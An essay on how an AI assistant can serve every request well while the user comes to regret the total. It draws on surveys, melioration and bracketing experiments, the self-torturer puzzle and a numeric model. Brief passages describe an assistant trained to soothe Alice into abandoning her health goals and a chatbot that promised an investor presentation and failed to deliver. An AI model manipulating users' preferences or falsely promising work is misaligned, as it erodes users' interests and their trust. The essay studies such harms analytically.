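# When each request to an AI is wanted but the person regrets the sum

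## What does it mean to want every request and regret the sum?

An AI assistant is a program that carries out requests made in ordinary language, such as to fix a spreadsheet, explain a contract or help someone answer their sister. Most assistants now run on large language models, software that learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. People tend to judge an assistant one answer at a time, but they also return to it, sometimes many times a day for months. A person can be glad of every answer and still regret the combined effect of those answers. Researchers have recently begun to treat this as a distinct problem. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) discusses "interaction harms", and *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) discusses "accumulative" risk.

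A programmer asks an AI assistant to write a function, a small piece of code that does one job. The programmer reads and tests it, is pleased that it works, and asks for the next one. After a year of this, all the functions still run, and the programmer would not call any of them a mistake. But when the programmer tries to write one alone, they can't, because they no longer know how to work without the assistant. They wish they had not let this happen.

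The programmer is invented, but Malouf (2026) tells a similar true story in *Stack Underflow*. Malouf has coded for over ten years, works at a large technology company, and had got into the habit of pasting work into an AI agent (an assistant that carries out whole tasks by itself) instead of thinking the work through. Then, half for fun, Malouf took a coding test. The problem was simple, and Malouf could have taught the solution but had trouble writing it out: "suddenly I can't build a tree in Java", a basic exercise in a common programming language. Malouf still had the broader sense of how a program should fit together.

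One engineer's essay doesn't tell us much about engineers in general, and the surveys give a milder picture. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 73.7% of the software practitioners surveyed named over-dependence on AI tools as a challenge and 64.2% named skill degradation, though they may not have experienced these problems themselves. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) asked 119 practitioners to imagine arriving at work and finding the tools gone. Of these, 45 described slower or harder work and 35 expected little or no difference, and they generally did not expect the work to stop. So the programmer who can't work at all without the tools is an extreme case for now, useful mainly as a clear example.

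### Four conditions

The literature calls the programmer a principal, meaning the person an AI acts for and whose wishes it should serve. The term comes from law and economics, and some AI companies use it more broadly. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, includes Anthropic itself and the businesses that build products on Claude as principals, along with users. The principal who matters here is the user, who makes the requests and lives with the result.

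The pattern is present when four things are true together:

1. The principal endorses each request when making it.
2. The assistant serves each request faithfully and competently.
3. The principal later judges the accumulated result to be worse than what they would have had by using the assistant less, or differently.
4. Nobody can point to a single response as the harmful one.

Under the first condition, a request is endorsed if the principal sincerely wants it fulfilled and knows its immediate effects. The programmer wanted a function, knew what a function was, and got one. They need not have foreseen how the year would turn out. If they had foreseen it and gone ahead anyway, they would have knowingly made a trade, and regret would be a much odder reaction.

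The second condition assumes more competence than real assistants have. They write faulty code, and practitioners know it. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verify what the AI produces. Assuming competence rules out bad functions as the reason for the programmer's regret.

Under the third condition, the principal judges whether the sum is regrettable. It is not enough for a manager to think the programmer's skills have declined, or for a columnist to think everyone's have. A lost skill is not enough by itself either. Malouf wonders whether AI will get better at writing and debugging code fast enough to make up for what engineers forget. A programmer who felt sure it would might not regret the loss, just as most people don't regret having forgotten long division. The principal can also be wrong about causes. Li and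 colleagues point out that if someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be turning to it because they are isolated, or both.

The last condition takes some getting used to. Removing any one of the year's functions would leave the programmer in the same place. Ibrahim and colleagues call harmful behaviour "compositional" when each response can look benign but the same pattern, repeated, has a worrying cumulative effect. They contrast it with toxic language and factual errors, which a reader can catch in one response. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to show how a series of good steps can have a bad total.

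The problem, then, lies in the trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of a person's interactions with an AI and the changes in the person along the way. The definition includes those changes because a log of the programmer's year would contain many requests and many good functions, but not the fading skill. Li and colleagues make the same point about chat histories, which record part of a trajectory but leave out how the user took the answers, what other advice they had, and what else was going on in their life.

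Repeated use is not necessarily bad. People also learn through repetition, and many will ask an assistant for a thousand things and be glad of the total. Li and colleagues ask whether a trajectory makes some specified bad outcome more likely, and they say explicitly that a long interaction is not itself the concern.

### The usual forms

When people do regret the total, the regret tends to be about one of four things.

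- Dependence is needing the assistant for things one could do, or could have learned to do, without it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults describe a need for chatbots so pervasive that they feel distress when one is unavailable.
- Deskilling is losing an ability, or failing to gain it, because something else now does the task. A physician who leans on AI tools at work may get worse at the same work unaided, and Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports early evidence of this in medicine and in software engineering.
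- Isolation is ending up with less human company or support than one wants. Someone takes each worry to a chatbot because it is always there, and slowly stops taking worries to people, a drift that *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes in its study of intimate relationships with conversational AI.
- Compulsive use is use that continues although the person, on reflection, wants to use the thing less. A writer for Android Authority tells how long conversations with a chatbot took the place of books and television in rare free moments, and calls the result an addiction.

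These can occur together or separately. The programmer has the first two for certain. They may also have some of the third, since questions put to the assistant often never reach a colleague. In a survey by de Souza Santos and colleagues, a clear majority of practitioners said they frequently rely on the tools instead of engaging with coworkers or meetings. The same researchers distinguish dependence from compulsion by how much control the user has. A dependent user mostly keeps control over the use and has practical reasons for it, while a compulsive user finds it hard to stop even when it does damage. The programmer could close the assistant at any moment, but couldn't do the work afterwards.

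### Why the pattern is a problem for alignment

AI alignment is, roughly, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), by the researcher Paul Christiano, gives a deliberately narrow definition, in which an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this intent alignment, a more exact name that distinguishes it from broader uses of the word "alignment". The operator is also called the principal.

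Christiano explains the idea with a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. This assistant will still make mistakes. They may misunderstand an instruction, know too little about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect, or know too little about H to see that the side effect is bad. Suppose the assistant buys apples because they believe H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. Christiano considers that assistant aligned because they were trying to do what H wants. Teaching them more about fruit or about H would make them a better assistant but not a more aligned one, since alignment on this view is about motive. An aligned assistant also tries to find out what H wants, which includes deciding when a question is worth interrupting H, though they may get that wrong too.

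The definition suggests two ways for an AI to fail its principal. It can try to do something other than what the principal wants, as in Christiano's stock example of a system that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Or it can try to do the right thing and fail, like an assistant whose functions crash. The remedy for the first failure is better motives, and the remedy for the second is more ability.

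The programmer's assistant does not seem to have lacked either willingness or ability. It tried to write the functions the programmer wanted, and it wrote them well. If anything, a more able assistant would have made things worse, because better functions give the programmer less reason to write one by hand. The pattern deserves attention from people who worry about AI because an AI that is both willing and able seems to leave its own principal worse off.

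One could reply that an assistant that didn't notice what the year was doing to the programmer was not really trying to do what they wanted, or was not capable enough to see it. Whether the assistant still counts as intent-aligned depends largely on how broadly "wants" is read, and Christiano conceded in 2018 that this was the most problematic part of the definition.

Anthropic's document discusses a case very close to the programmer's. Anthropic wants Claude to attend to what users want from the interaction at hand and also to their long-term flourishing, and it considers reliance acceptable when the person "would endorse on reflection" relying in that way. Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic says the case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't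 in their interest. But the programmer never said they wanted to improve, and for most of the year there was little evidence that the dependence was bad for them, since on any given day they just wanted the code.

A good senior colleague would probably have noticed anyway, and somewhere around the fortieth function would have asked whether the programmer wanted to try the next one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mentors, who keep track of someone's progress and will put that person's growth ahead of the immediate result, with current AI systems, which it calls "short-sighted collaborators" that give instant and complete answers.

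The usual ways of checking an assistant would not have caught the problem. The normal method is request-by-request evaluation, which scores each response separately and does not score what the responses do together. Ibrahim and colleagues cite reviews which found that most safety evaluations look at single responses to prompts that researchers wrote. Something similar holds for training, where Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that success is whatever the user endorses at the end of the turn. By that standard, every function from the programmer's year passes, and the programmer would have agreed at the time.

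### What the pattern is not

Several more familiar troubles resemble this one, and each of them breaks at least one of the four conditions.

A wrong or deceptive answer serves a single request badly, and one can identify the answer at fault. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from overdependence, which builds up as a person keeps handing over tasks they could do themselves. Flattery, or sycophancy, which Anderson and colleagues define as unjustified agreement or endorsement, is a fault in the individual reply, however much the user enjoys it. An informed gamble that turns out badly, such as putting one's savings into a single company after hearing the odds, results from one decision with a known risk, whereas the programmer never made a decision about the year as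 a whole.

Real cases can be less clear than the programmer's. Li and colleagues imagine a user who repeatedly asks an assistant whether some disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress and offers a plausible reading of events. Over many sessions the assistant keeps validating the same account, and the user finds it harder to consider others. Reasonable people could read the same transcript and disagree about whether each reply was faultless or slightly too agreeable. If the replies were too agreeable, flattery is partly to blame. That doubt doesn't arise with the programmer, because the code ran and there was no flattery.

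## How can every step look good when the total is bad?

The programmer's code worked and nobody flattered them, so whatever went wrong lies in how the requests add up. This can happen in two easily confused ways. A request may do harm that appears later, in other tasks, where nobody connects it with the request. Or the harm from each request may be too small to notice at any time, although a thousand such requests plainly change the person who makes them. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on delayed harms. Philosophers have mostly argued about unnoticeable ones, and they still disagree about whether any single step in such a series is a mistake.

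### Costs that turn up later

Economists call the harm a factory's smoke does to its neighbours an externality, because it falls on people who had no part in the decision. In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) use "internality" for a good or bad effect of a choice on the chooser's own later self that the chooser ignores or underweighs. They link internalities to melioration, the habit of choosing whatever is most rewarding now while ignoring how that choice changes the rewards of later ones.

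Their example is a consumer who eats nothing but hamburger and caviar. Hamburger tastes the same however much of it the consumer has had lately, but caviar quickly becomes less enjoyable when eaten often. Someone who took this into account would ration the caviar and stop while it still tasted better than hamburger. A meliorator considers only which food would taste better right now, and so keeps choosing caviar until it is no longer a treat and tastes no better than hamburger.

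A single equation covers both eaters. Let U₁ be the consumer's satisfaction in the present period and U₂ their satisfaction in the next one. C₁ and H₁ are the amounts of caviar and hamburger they eat now, and P_C and P_H are the prices. The consumer has no reason to shift any more money from one food to the other when

(∂U₁/∂C₁ + μ · ∂U₂/∂C₁) / P_C = (∂U₁/∂H₁) / P_H

The right-hand side is the satisfaction that a little more spending on hamburger would bring. On the left, ∂U₁/∂C₁ is the pleasure of a little more caviar today, and ∂U₂/∂C₁ is its effect on later satisfaction, which is negative here. The weight μ (mu) runs from 0 to 1. At μ = 1 the consumer counts the later effect in full and does as well as possible over both periods. At μ = 0 the consumer ignores the later effect and is a pure meliorator who eats too much caviar.

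Finding out where real people fall on this scale requires a situation in which the two strategies lead to different behaviour. Herrnstein and colleagues describe an early experiment of this kind, from 1986. Each of 17 people sat in front of two keys and a light. When the light was on, pressing either key earned two cents, and then the person had to wait for the light to come back on. The wait was always two seconds shorter after one key than after the other, but both waits grew longer the more often the person had chosen the faster key in the last ten presses. Everyone got 100 practice presses and then ten minutes to earn real money. The experimenters advised them to fit in as many presses as possible but did not explain the rule that set the waits.

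The best strategy was to press the slower key every time except for the last few presses, when little time remained for a choice to affect later ones. None of the 17 did this. All but one chose the faster key more often than the slower one, and more than 40% chose it at least 90% of the time. Always choosing the faster key was the least efficient strategy and earned 67% as much as the best one.

The stakes were a few dollars, so this hardly proves that people run their lives the same way. Herrnstein and colleagues call melioration, in this form, clearly inadequate as a general theory of human choice. People go hungry during the day to enjoy their dinner, and put up with boring exercise. The 1993 experiments were an attempt to find out when people take later effects into account.

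In these experiments, people chose repeatedly between two options on a screen, and each option's payoff depended on their recent choices. In one version, with 64 subjects, the payoffs depended on either the last 6 choices or the last 20. On a scale where 1 means perfect maximizing, subjects averaged 0.81 with the shorter history and 0.67 with the longer one. Slower-acting penalties were harder to respond to. In another version, the penalty was a delay and only the last three choices mattered, which covered about 15 seconds. Subjects still fell well short of the best they could have done.

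The form of the penalty also mattered. When the tempting option made later coins drop more slowly, people chose it almost 80% of the time. When it made later coins worth less, and the screen showed each coin's value, they chose it only about 30% of the time. Seeing the penalty as a number probably helped, though the researchers also suspected impatience, since waiting is unpleasant in itself.

In the last experiment, 12 subjects read a hint about the later effect. They learned that choosing one option repeatedly would speed up both options and that choosing the other repeatedly would slow both down, but only three came close to maximizing. When the researchers asked subjects why they had defied the hint, some had no clear answer, and others said they hadn't believed it or that their own results had led them to doubt it. Their doubt is understandable, because the tempting option was faster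 each time they tried it.

A programmer might become a meliorator because they don't realize that delegating slows down their later work, because they realize it but don't know how much delegating is too much, or because they know both and still want the function finished now. Herrnstein and colleagues call the first two kinds of reason "cognitive" and the third "motivational". Their results point mostly to cognitive reasons, with impatience playing a small part.

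Outside the laboratory, proverbs and customs give people some protection. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that many of these, such as the nine-to-five working day, exist partly because our choices tend to go wrong when we make them one at a time. People have had little time to develop a similar custom for how many functions to delegate to an AI.

Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) had already argued in *Melioration* that this is especially likely with "distributed choices", which a person makes bit by bit over a period, such as how much to exercise, save or work. People's complaints about their own behaviour seem to cluster around these choices. When people say they work too hard, waste time or overspend, they rarely mean one evening or one purchase. Herrnstein and Prelec conclude that such choices can be predictably bad by the person's own preferences, which is also the standard people use when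 they regret them. Asking an assistant for help is also a distributed choice, because people do it one request at a time.

### Deciding one thing at a time

Melioration concerns choices that come one after another. People can make a similar mistake even when they face all the choices at once, through what economists call narrow bracketing. This means deciding each of many linked choices by itself instead of weighing them together (broad bracketing).

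In the classic demonstration, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two decisions at the same time. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people preferred the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second, and 73% chose both. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the two totals, everybody chose the better one.

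The effect is weaker with real money. In a later study by Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker, 28% of people chose the worse pair when the choices had real payoffs and 11% chose the better one, according to a 2020 draft of a paper by Ellis and Freeman. Ellis and Freeman also point out that this kind of evidence can show that people fail to bracket broadly but not that they bracket narrowly, since there are many other ways to get a combined decision wrong.

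Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed a test to tell these apart. They split each decision into parts and paid people only according to the total. The same part appeared in several decisions, so they could check whether a person treated it the same way regardless of what else was on offer, as a narrow bracketer would. They could also check whether the person's totals made sense as choices among all the possible totals, as a broad bracketer's would. The decisions involved investing, dividing money between people, and shopping for imaginary goods whose value the experimenters had fixed. Between 40% and 43% of subjects were consistent with narrow bracketing, and 0% to 16% with broad bracketing. Many fit neither pattern exactly. After adjusting for how easy each pattern is to satisfy by chance, they found that narrow bracketing best described 74% of subjects, broad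 bracketing 13%, and something in between 6%.

The participants in these experiments saw every part of the decision in a single session. The programmer's choices came months apart, with other work in between. That presumably makes them harder to weigh together, though the experiments didn't test this.

### The programmer's year in numbers

The programmer's case fits a model as simple as the two-key experiment. The numbers are invented, and only the structure matters. Let x be the share of the last ten tasks that the programmer delegated to the assistant. A task takes 4 + 3x hours by hand and 3 + 3x hours with the assistant. The 3x is the time added by lost practice. It applies to assisted work too, because someone out of practice also takes longer to explain what they want and check what they get.

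| Share of last ten tasks delegated | Hours by hand | Hours with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (x = 0) | 4 | 3 |
| Half (x = 0.5) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| All (x = 1) | 7 | 6 |

In every row, the assistant saves exactly one hour, so a programmer who considers only the current task will always delegate it, and for that task the choice is right. But a programmer who always delegates ends up in the bottom row, spending 6 hours on each task, compared with 4 for one who never delegates and stays in the top row.

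The extra hours come from the tasks that follow. Delegating one task raises x by 0.1 for the next ten tasks, which makes each of them 0.3 hours (18 minutes) longer. So each delegation saves 1 hour today and adds 3 hours over the next ten tasks, a net loss of 2. The programmer delegates whenever 1 is greater than 3μ, so they go wrong whenever μ, the weight they give the future, is less than a third of what it should be.

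The decline is hard to notice at first. A programmer who has always worked by hand and starts delegating everything finishes the first task in 3 hours, the second in 3.3 and the third in 3.6. The fifth is the first to take longer than the old 4 hours, and by then doing it by hand would take 5.2. In total time, the programmer is ahead through the seventh task and falls behind on the eighth.

Going back to working by hand is just as hard. With x at 1, the first task takes 7 hours by hand, against 6 with the assistant. The second takes 6.7. The programmer's total time stays above what delegating would have taken for the first seven tasks, or more than forty hours of work, and falls below it only on the eighth. A programmer who gave up after three days would have real evidence that working by hand was slower.

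The example also meets the condition that nobody can point to a single response as the harmful one. Every function did the same amount of damage. Removing any one would save the programmer two hours, spread so thinly over later tasks that they would probably never notice.

If we replace the 3 in front of x with a number k, a task takes 4 + kx hours by hand and 3 + kx with the assistant. Always delegating then takes 3 + k hours a task, and never delegating still takes 4. Always delegating therefore saves time overall when k is below 1 and loses time when k is above 1. If k is 0.5, the programmer who always delegates still loses some ability, since a task by hand would now take them 4.5 hours instead of 4. But they spend only 3.5 hours on each task, so if time is all they care about, they have nothing to regret. The effects of the requests accumulate whether k is above or below 1, so accumulation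 alone doesn't prove a net harm. That depends on the size of k, which for real skills has to be measured by experiment.

The amount of work left also matters. With k at 3, a programmer who has only three tasks left after the present one should delegate it, because doing so saves a full hour now and adds only 0.9 hours later. Someone about to retire or change careers can therefore delegate without worrying much about the later hours. A student at the start of a career has many more tasks ahead, so those hours are likely to exceed the saving.

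The model also helps to separate melioration from narrow bracketing. *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* reports a proof that bracketing makes no difference to people's choices if and only if their preferences are additive, meaning that the value of two bundles together is always the sum of their separate values. Hours in this model add up, so a programmer who saw that each delegation saves one hour and loses three could decide every task by itself and never go wrong. The harm comes from leaving out the three lost hours. Bracketing would do harm of its own if the hours didn't simply add up, for instance if the tenth hour of a working day were much more miserable than the second. Then even someone who knew every effect of each task could go wrong by considering each one alone.

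### Costs too small to notice

A careful person with a stopwatch could detect eighteen extra minutes a task. But suppose the programmer's skill fades so slowly that no test could detect a difference before and after any one function. Then no one could trace extra time on any later task to that function, even though the difference is obvious after a thousand functions.

The philosopher Warren Quinn introduced a stark example of this in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), and it has had its own literature since. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, quotes the set-up. Someone agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through the body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little from one setting to the next that the wearer can't feel the change. At the start of each week she may try out all the settings. Then the dial returns to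 where it was, and she can either stay there or move up by one. Each move up earns her $10,000 and can never be reversed.

At every setting she seems to have a good reason to move up, since the next setting feels the same and brings another $10,000. But at setting 1,000 she is in so much pain that she would gladly return the whole $10 million to switch the device off. So she prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet she prefers 0 to 1,000. The standard theory of rational choice rules out such circular preferences, because the settings can't be numbered so that the preferred one always has the higher number.

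White describes the same reasoning about buying a doughnut on his way to the train. One doughnut would make practically no difference to his weight, health or bank account, no matter how many he has already eaten.

Better foresight would have helped with delayed harms, but it doesn't seem to help here. The people at the two keys didn't know that the fast key would slow them down, whereas the self-torturer has all the information she could want. She can visit setting 1,000 every week and feel exactly what it is like. Turning the dial doesn't make the later offers worse either, since each one brings the same money for the same tiny change in current. Even knowing all this, she seems to have good reason to go on at each step.

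Real users rarely know that much. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a variant in which the self-torturer has amnesia. He forgets each earlier turn of the dial, thinks his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect another offer. It seems perfectly rational for him to take the money each time, even though he ends in the same agony. A programmer on an ordinary working day is somewhere between this self-torturer and the original. They remember last week's functions and could guess at next week's, but they aren't thinking about them.

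### Should she just make a plan?

The most common answer is that the self-torturer should choose a sensible stopping place at the start, say 300, and stick to it. Almost any number in a broad middle range would do. It is harder to explain why she should stop when she gets there, since 301 feels no worse and pays more. Quinn himself thought she should still follow a reasonable plan if she correctly foresaw all the facts when she made it. Another philosopher, Michael Bratman, argues that it's irrational to abandon a plan when you can foresee regretting that you did.

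White accepts that planning is reasonable practical advice, but thinks the lack of a plan, or the failure to keep to one, doesn't identify the mistake. He imagines a self-torturer who makes no plan. She assumes she will stop before the pain gets too bad, takes the money every week, and ends up at 1,000. She has clearly gone wrong, though she had no plan to abandon. Her failure to plan isn't the real error either, because she could have failed to plan just as badly and still avoided that error by happening to stop at a comfortable setting. This objection matters here because hardly anyone plans how often they will ask an assistant for help.

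### Can a pattern be irrational when no step is?

Tenenbaum and Raffman give a more surprising answer. They say that most of what people want consists of vague projects, which have no definite point of success and take many small actions, none of them individually necessary. For example, someone who is writing a book can truthfully tell herself, while reading the newspaper, that one more article won't stop her from finishing the book. But if she acts on that thought every time it is true, she will never finish it.

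Such a project, on their account, requires a person to do enough over the whole period, but gives only permissions at single moments. The writer may go back to her desk now, even if another article would be more pleasant and would do the book no harm, but she doesn't have to go back now. If she never does, she has been irrational over the whole period without being irrational at any one moment. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality". The self-torturer has the vague project of living a relatively pain-free life. She has to stop somewhere and may stop at any of many settings, but no single extra turn would be the mistake.

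Tenenbaum and Raffman's strongest evidence is the case of Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the self-torturer's at some fairly high setting of the dial. Researchers offer him $100,000 (the rate per step in Tenenbaum and Raffman's version of the puzzle) for an injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't detect, and they will make no more offers. Surely he may accept. The self-torturer takes the same step, from the same starting pain and for the same payment, so if the step is fine for Barry, it's hard to say that the step itself is wrong. Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore propose that any solution should show both that the self-torturer must stop before the end of the series and that anyone facing only one of her choices may turn the dial.

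Remaining a competent programmer looks like a vague project too. It takes practice, but not on any particular day or function. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, the programmer could have made each of the year's requests rationally and still have acted irrationally over the year.

White objects that the account doesn't settle when a person may set aside the better option for the sake of a vague project. He imagines working on an article in an office near a nuclear power plant that has begun to leak radiation. Finishing the article and living a long and healthy life are both vague projects. He should obviously leave, since he can write at home without harming the article, and staying would probably shorten his life a good deal. The natural explanation is that a person should take an option that clearly helps one project when refusing it would do no appreciable good to any other. But by that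 principle, the self-torturer should take the money every time.

White's own answer is that the self-torturer should move from one setting to the next only if that step could have belonged to a plan that it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not she adopted one. She therefore has to compare each setting with all the earlier ones, not only the one just before it. White borrows a method for this from the philosopher Erik Carlson. If the self-torturer has definite preferences between every pair of settings, she should go no further than the highest setting that she prefers to every lower one. If the comparisons are too fine for that, she can look at every fiftieth setting. For example, if she finds 300 better than 250, 200 and everything below, but finds 350 worse than some earlier stop, she should stop at 300.

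This also deals with one-off choices like Barry's, because whether the step from 799 to 800 makes sense depends on the alternatives. Someone who can choose only between 799 and 800 should take 800 and the extra money. But for someone who could have stopped at 300, no sensible plan would have included that step.

The rule has conditions that exempt many people. It applies only if the person knew enough at the start to make a plan, knew or should have known that some plans would be bad, and has since learned or experienced nothing relevant that they couldn't have foreseen. A programmer who couldn't have known what a year of delegating would do hasn't broken White's rule, however much they regret the result. A programmer who had read a few articles on the subject and watched a colleague go through it might have broken it.

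### Or are the tiny costs real?

Other philosophers think the puzzle comes from a mistake about imperceptible differences. *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer (2011)*, a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, argues that two pains can differ even if a person can't tell them apart. If setting 0 felt exactly like setting 1, and 1 exactly like 2, and so on, then 0 would feel exactly like 1,000, which it doesn't. So at least some steps must make the pain worse, even if the self-torturer can't identify them by comparing neighbouring settings. She is just uncertain about where best to stop, and people often make decisions under uncertainty.

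In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) make a similar case using something measurable. Suppose the self-torturer notes many times at each setting how she feels, using descriptions such as "no discomfort" and "mild pain". Her answers will vary a little even at one setting. If every setting produced exactly the same mix of answers as the one before, the last would produce the same mix as the first. It doesn't, so the mix must shift somewhere. In their example, moving from setting 10 to setting 11 raises the chance of slight discomfort at any given moment from 18% to 19%. She would never notice this by trying one setting and then the other. But it adds, on average, about a quarter of an hour of slight discomfort to each day, and she will wear the device for the rest of her life.

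They also suggest why each step looks so good. When two options are alike in one respect and clearly different in another, people often ignore the first respect and decide on the second. Neighbouring settings seem alike in pain and differ by $10,000, so people decide on the money. Pain comes back into the decision only when someone compares the first setting with the last, and then it outweighs the money. Tversky had produced circular preferences in experiments by setting up series of choices in this way. The programmer may well have decided like this too. Each day, their skill would end up about the same with or without the assistant, but the time spent would differ, so they decided on time.

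A later post by Chappell, *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer (2016)*, turns the point into arithmetic. If a hundred steps are a bad bargain taken together, then on average each step is a bad bargain. In symbols, let V(n) be how good things are for the self-torturer at setting n, counting both pain and money. Then

V(100) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(100) − V(99)]

If the left-hand side is negative, at least one bracket on the right must be negative, and the step in that bracket was a mistake. This follows as long as each setting has a value that one can add and subtract. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that each setting has such a value. They think a person can care about living a relatively pain-free life without any number that measures how much a single turn of the dial contributes to it. Chappell finds this hard to believe, and asks why anyone would mind an increase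 from 19 to 25 units of pain more than an increase from 0 to 19, just because the phrase "relatively pain-free" stops applying somewhere between 19 and 25.

Tenenbaum and Raffman have a reply that doesn't depend on imperceptible feelings. Suppose each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The standard theory then implies that either every cigarette is worth smoking or none is. But smoking a few and then quitting seems perfectly reasonable. A defender of the standard theory could accept the implication, since it isn't obvious why the third cigarette should be fine and the three-thousandth a mistake if they are identical in pleasure and risk.

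In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson explains how some step can be at fault even though nobody can say which. He compares the puzzle to the paradox of the heap, or sorites. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet after enough removals the heap is gone. Most philosophers conclude that one of the removals does make the difference, though it is either unknowable or indeterminate which one. Elson thinks the same is true of the dial. The first turns are clearly worth the money, the last ones clearly aren't, and in between is a blurry region where the extra pain begins to outweigh the extra money. The self-torturer should stop somewhere in that region. Elson admits that this leaves the hardest version of the puzzle unsolved. Pain is bad because of how it feels, so if a step really makes no difference to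 how she feels, it's hard to see what could justify turning down $10,000.

In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore accepts that moving up always satisfies the self-torturer's preferences better than staying put, but argues that some steps are still wrong because they fail a further condition.

The view that tiny harms are real seems more convincing for the programmer than for the self-torturer. Losing a skill is bad because of what the person can no longer do, so a loss can be real even when it is far too small to notice. Elson's worry about pains that nobody feels therefore doesn't apply to skills. Loneliness is closer to pain, since much of what is bad about it is how it feels.

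Tenenbaum and Raffman have a better case if the programmer cares about something such as being able to manage without the assistant, and doesn't mind small changes in skill above or below that threshold. But we can still calculate an average loss for each step. Suppose that delegating a thousand functions takes the programmer from managing to not managing, and that they would work 2,000 hours to get the ability back. That is an average loss of 2 hours per function, while delegating each one saved 1 hour. Tenenbaum and Raffman could answer that this average describes the thousand functions together, and doesn't show that anything was wrong with delegating the four-hundredth.

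### What a score for each request could catch

Suppose someone judges the programmer's assistant by scoring its responses one at a time. If the programmer rates each function on receiving it, the rating will reflect little besides the hour saved. If the trouble is a delayed loss of time, a fuller score would include it. Subtracting the 3 hours that each delegation adds to the next ten tasks changes its score from a gain of 1 hour to a loss of 2, so every function in the year counts as a loss. If k, the number of hours added, is only 0.5, each delegation gains half an hour and the evaluator can leave the programmer alone. Finding k requires following people through many tasks, but once evaluators know it, they can go back to scoring single requests.

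If the loss from each request is too small to notice, whether a fuller score would work depends on who is right about the self-torturer. On the view that Chappell, Voorhoeve and Binmore defend, it would still work in principle, because an evaluator could measure the loss over a long stretch and assign each request its share. On White's view, the evaluator would also need to know where the person started and what else they could have done since, because the same request might be fine for one person and a mistake for another. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, an evaluator could know every effect of every request, score each one correctly, and find nothing wrong with any of them, even though the year as a whole was a failure.

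## Whose verdict counts, the person who asks or the person who regrets?

The programmer was happy with each function but regretted the year as a whole. If we define the pattern by regret, we treat the later judgement as the right one, and it isn't obvious that we should. People change their minds for bad reasons as well as good ones, and a year of using an assistant may have contributed to the change.

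### Three possible judges

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. In a second version, the assistant has learned in training that Alice is more satisfied when it soothes her worries than when it keeps encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, though the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified.

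We could ask Alice for her verdict as she makes each request, when she looks back on them, or before she starts, when she can think about the whole series.

The Alice who asks is the one who will eat the dinner, and she knows what kind of day she has had. Respecting an adult usually means taking her word for what she wants now. But she is judging only one dinner, and she can be right about it without considering how it affects later ones or what she would think of a hundred like it.

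What she feels now may also be a poor guide to how she is doing. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in the spring of 2025. Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. Rhonda, a business owner, felt that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. She kept using her chatbot even after it said it would build a presentation for investors and then failed to, ten hours before the meeting. Travis liked the help with data analysis, but caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". The researchers recorded how people felt, not what they could do unaided, so the study cannot show whether Rhonda or Travis was right.

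The person looking back has seen how things turned out. By December the programmer knows what it is like to face an empty file and be unable to start, which they couldn't have known in January. But the year has also shaped the person who now judges it, as it did with the contented Alice.

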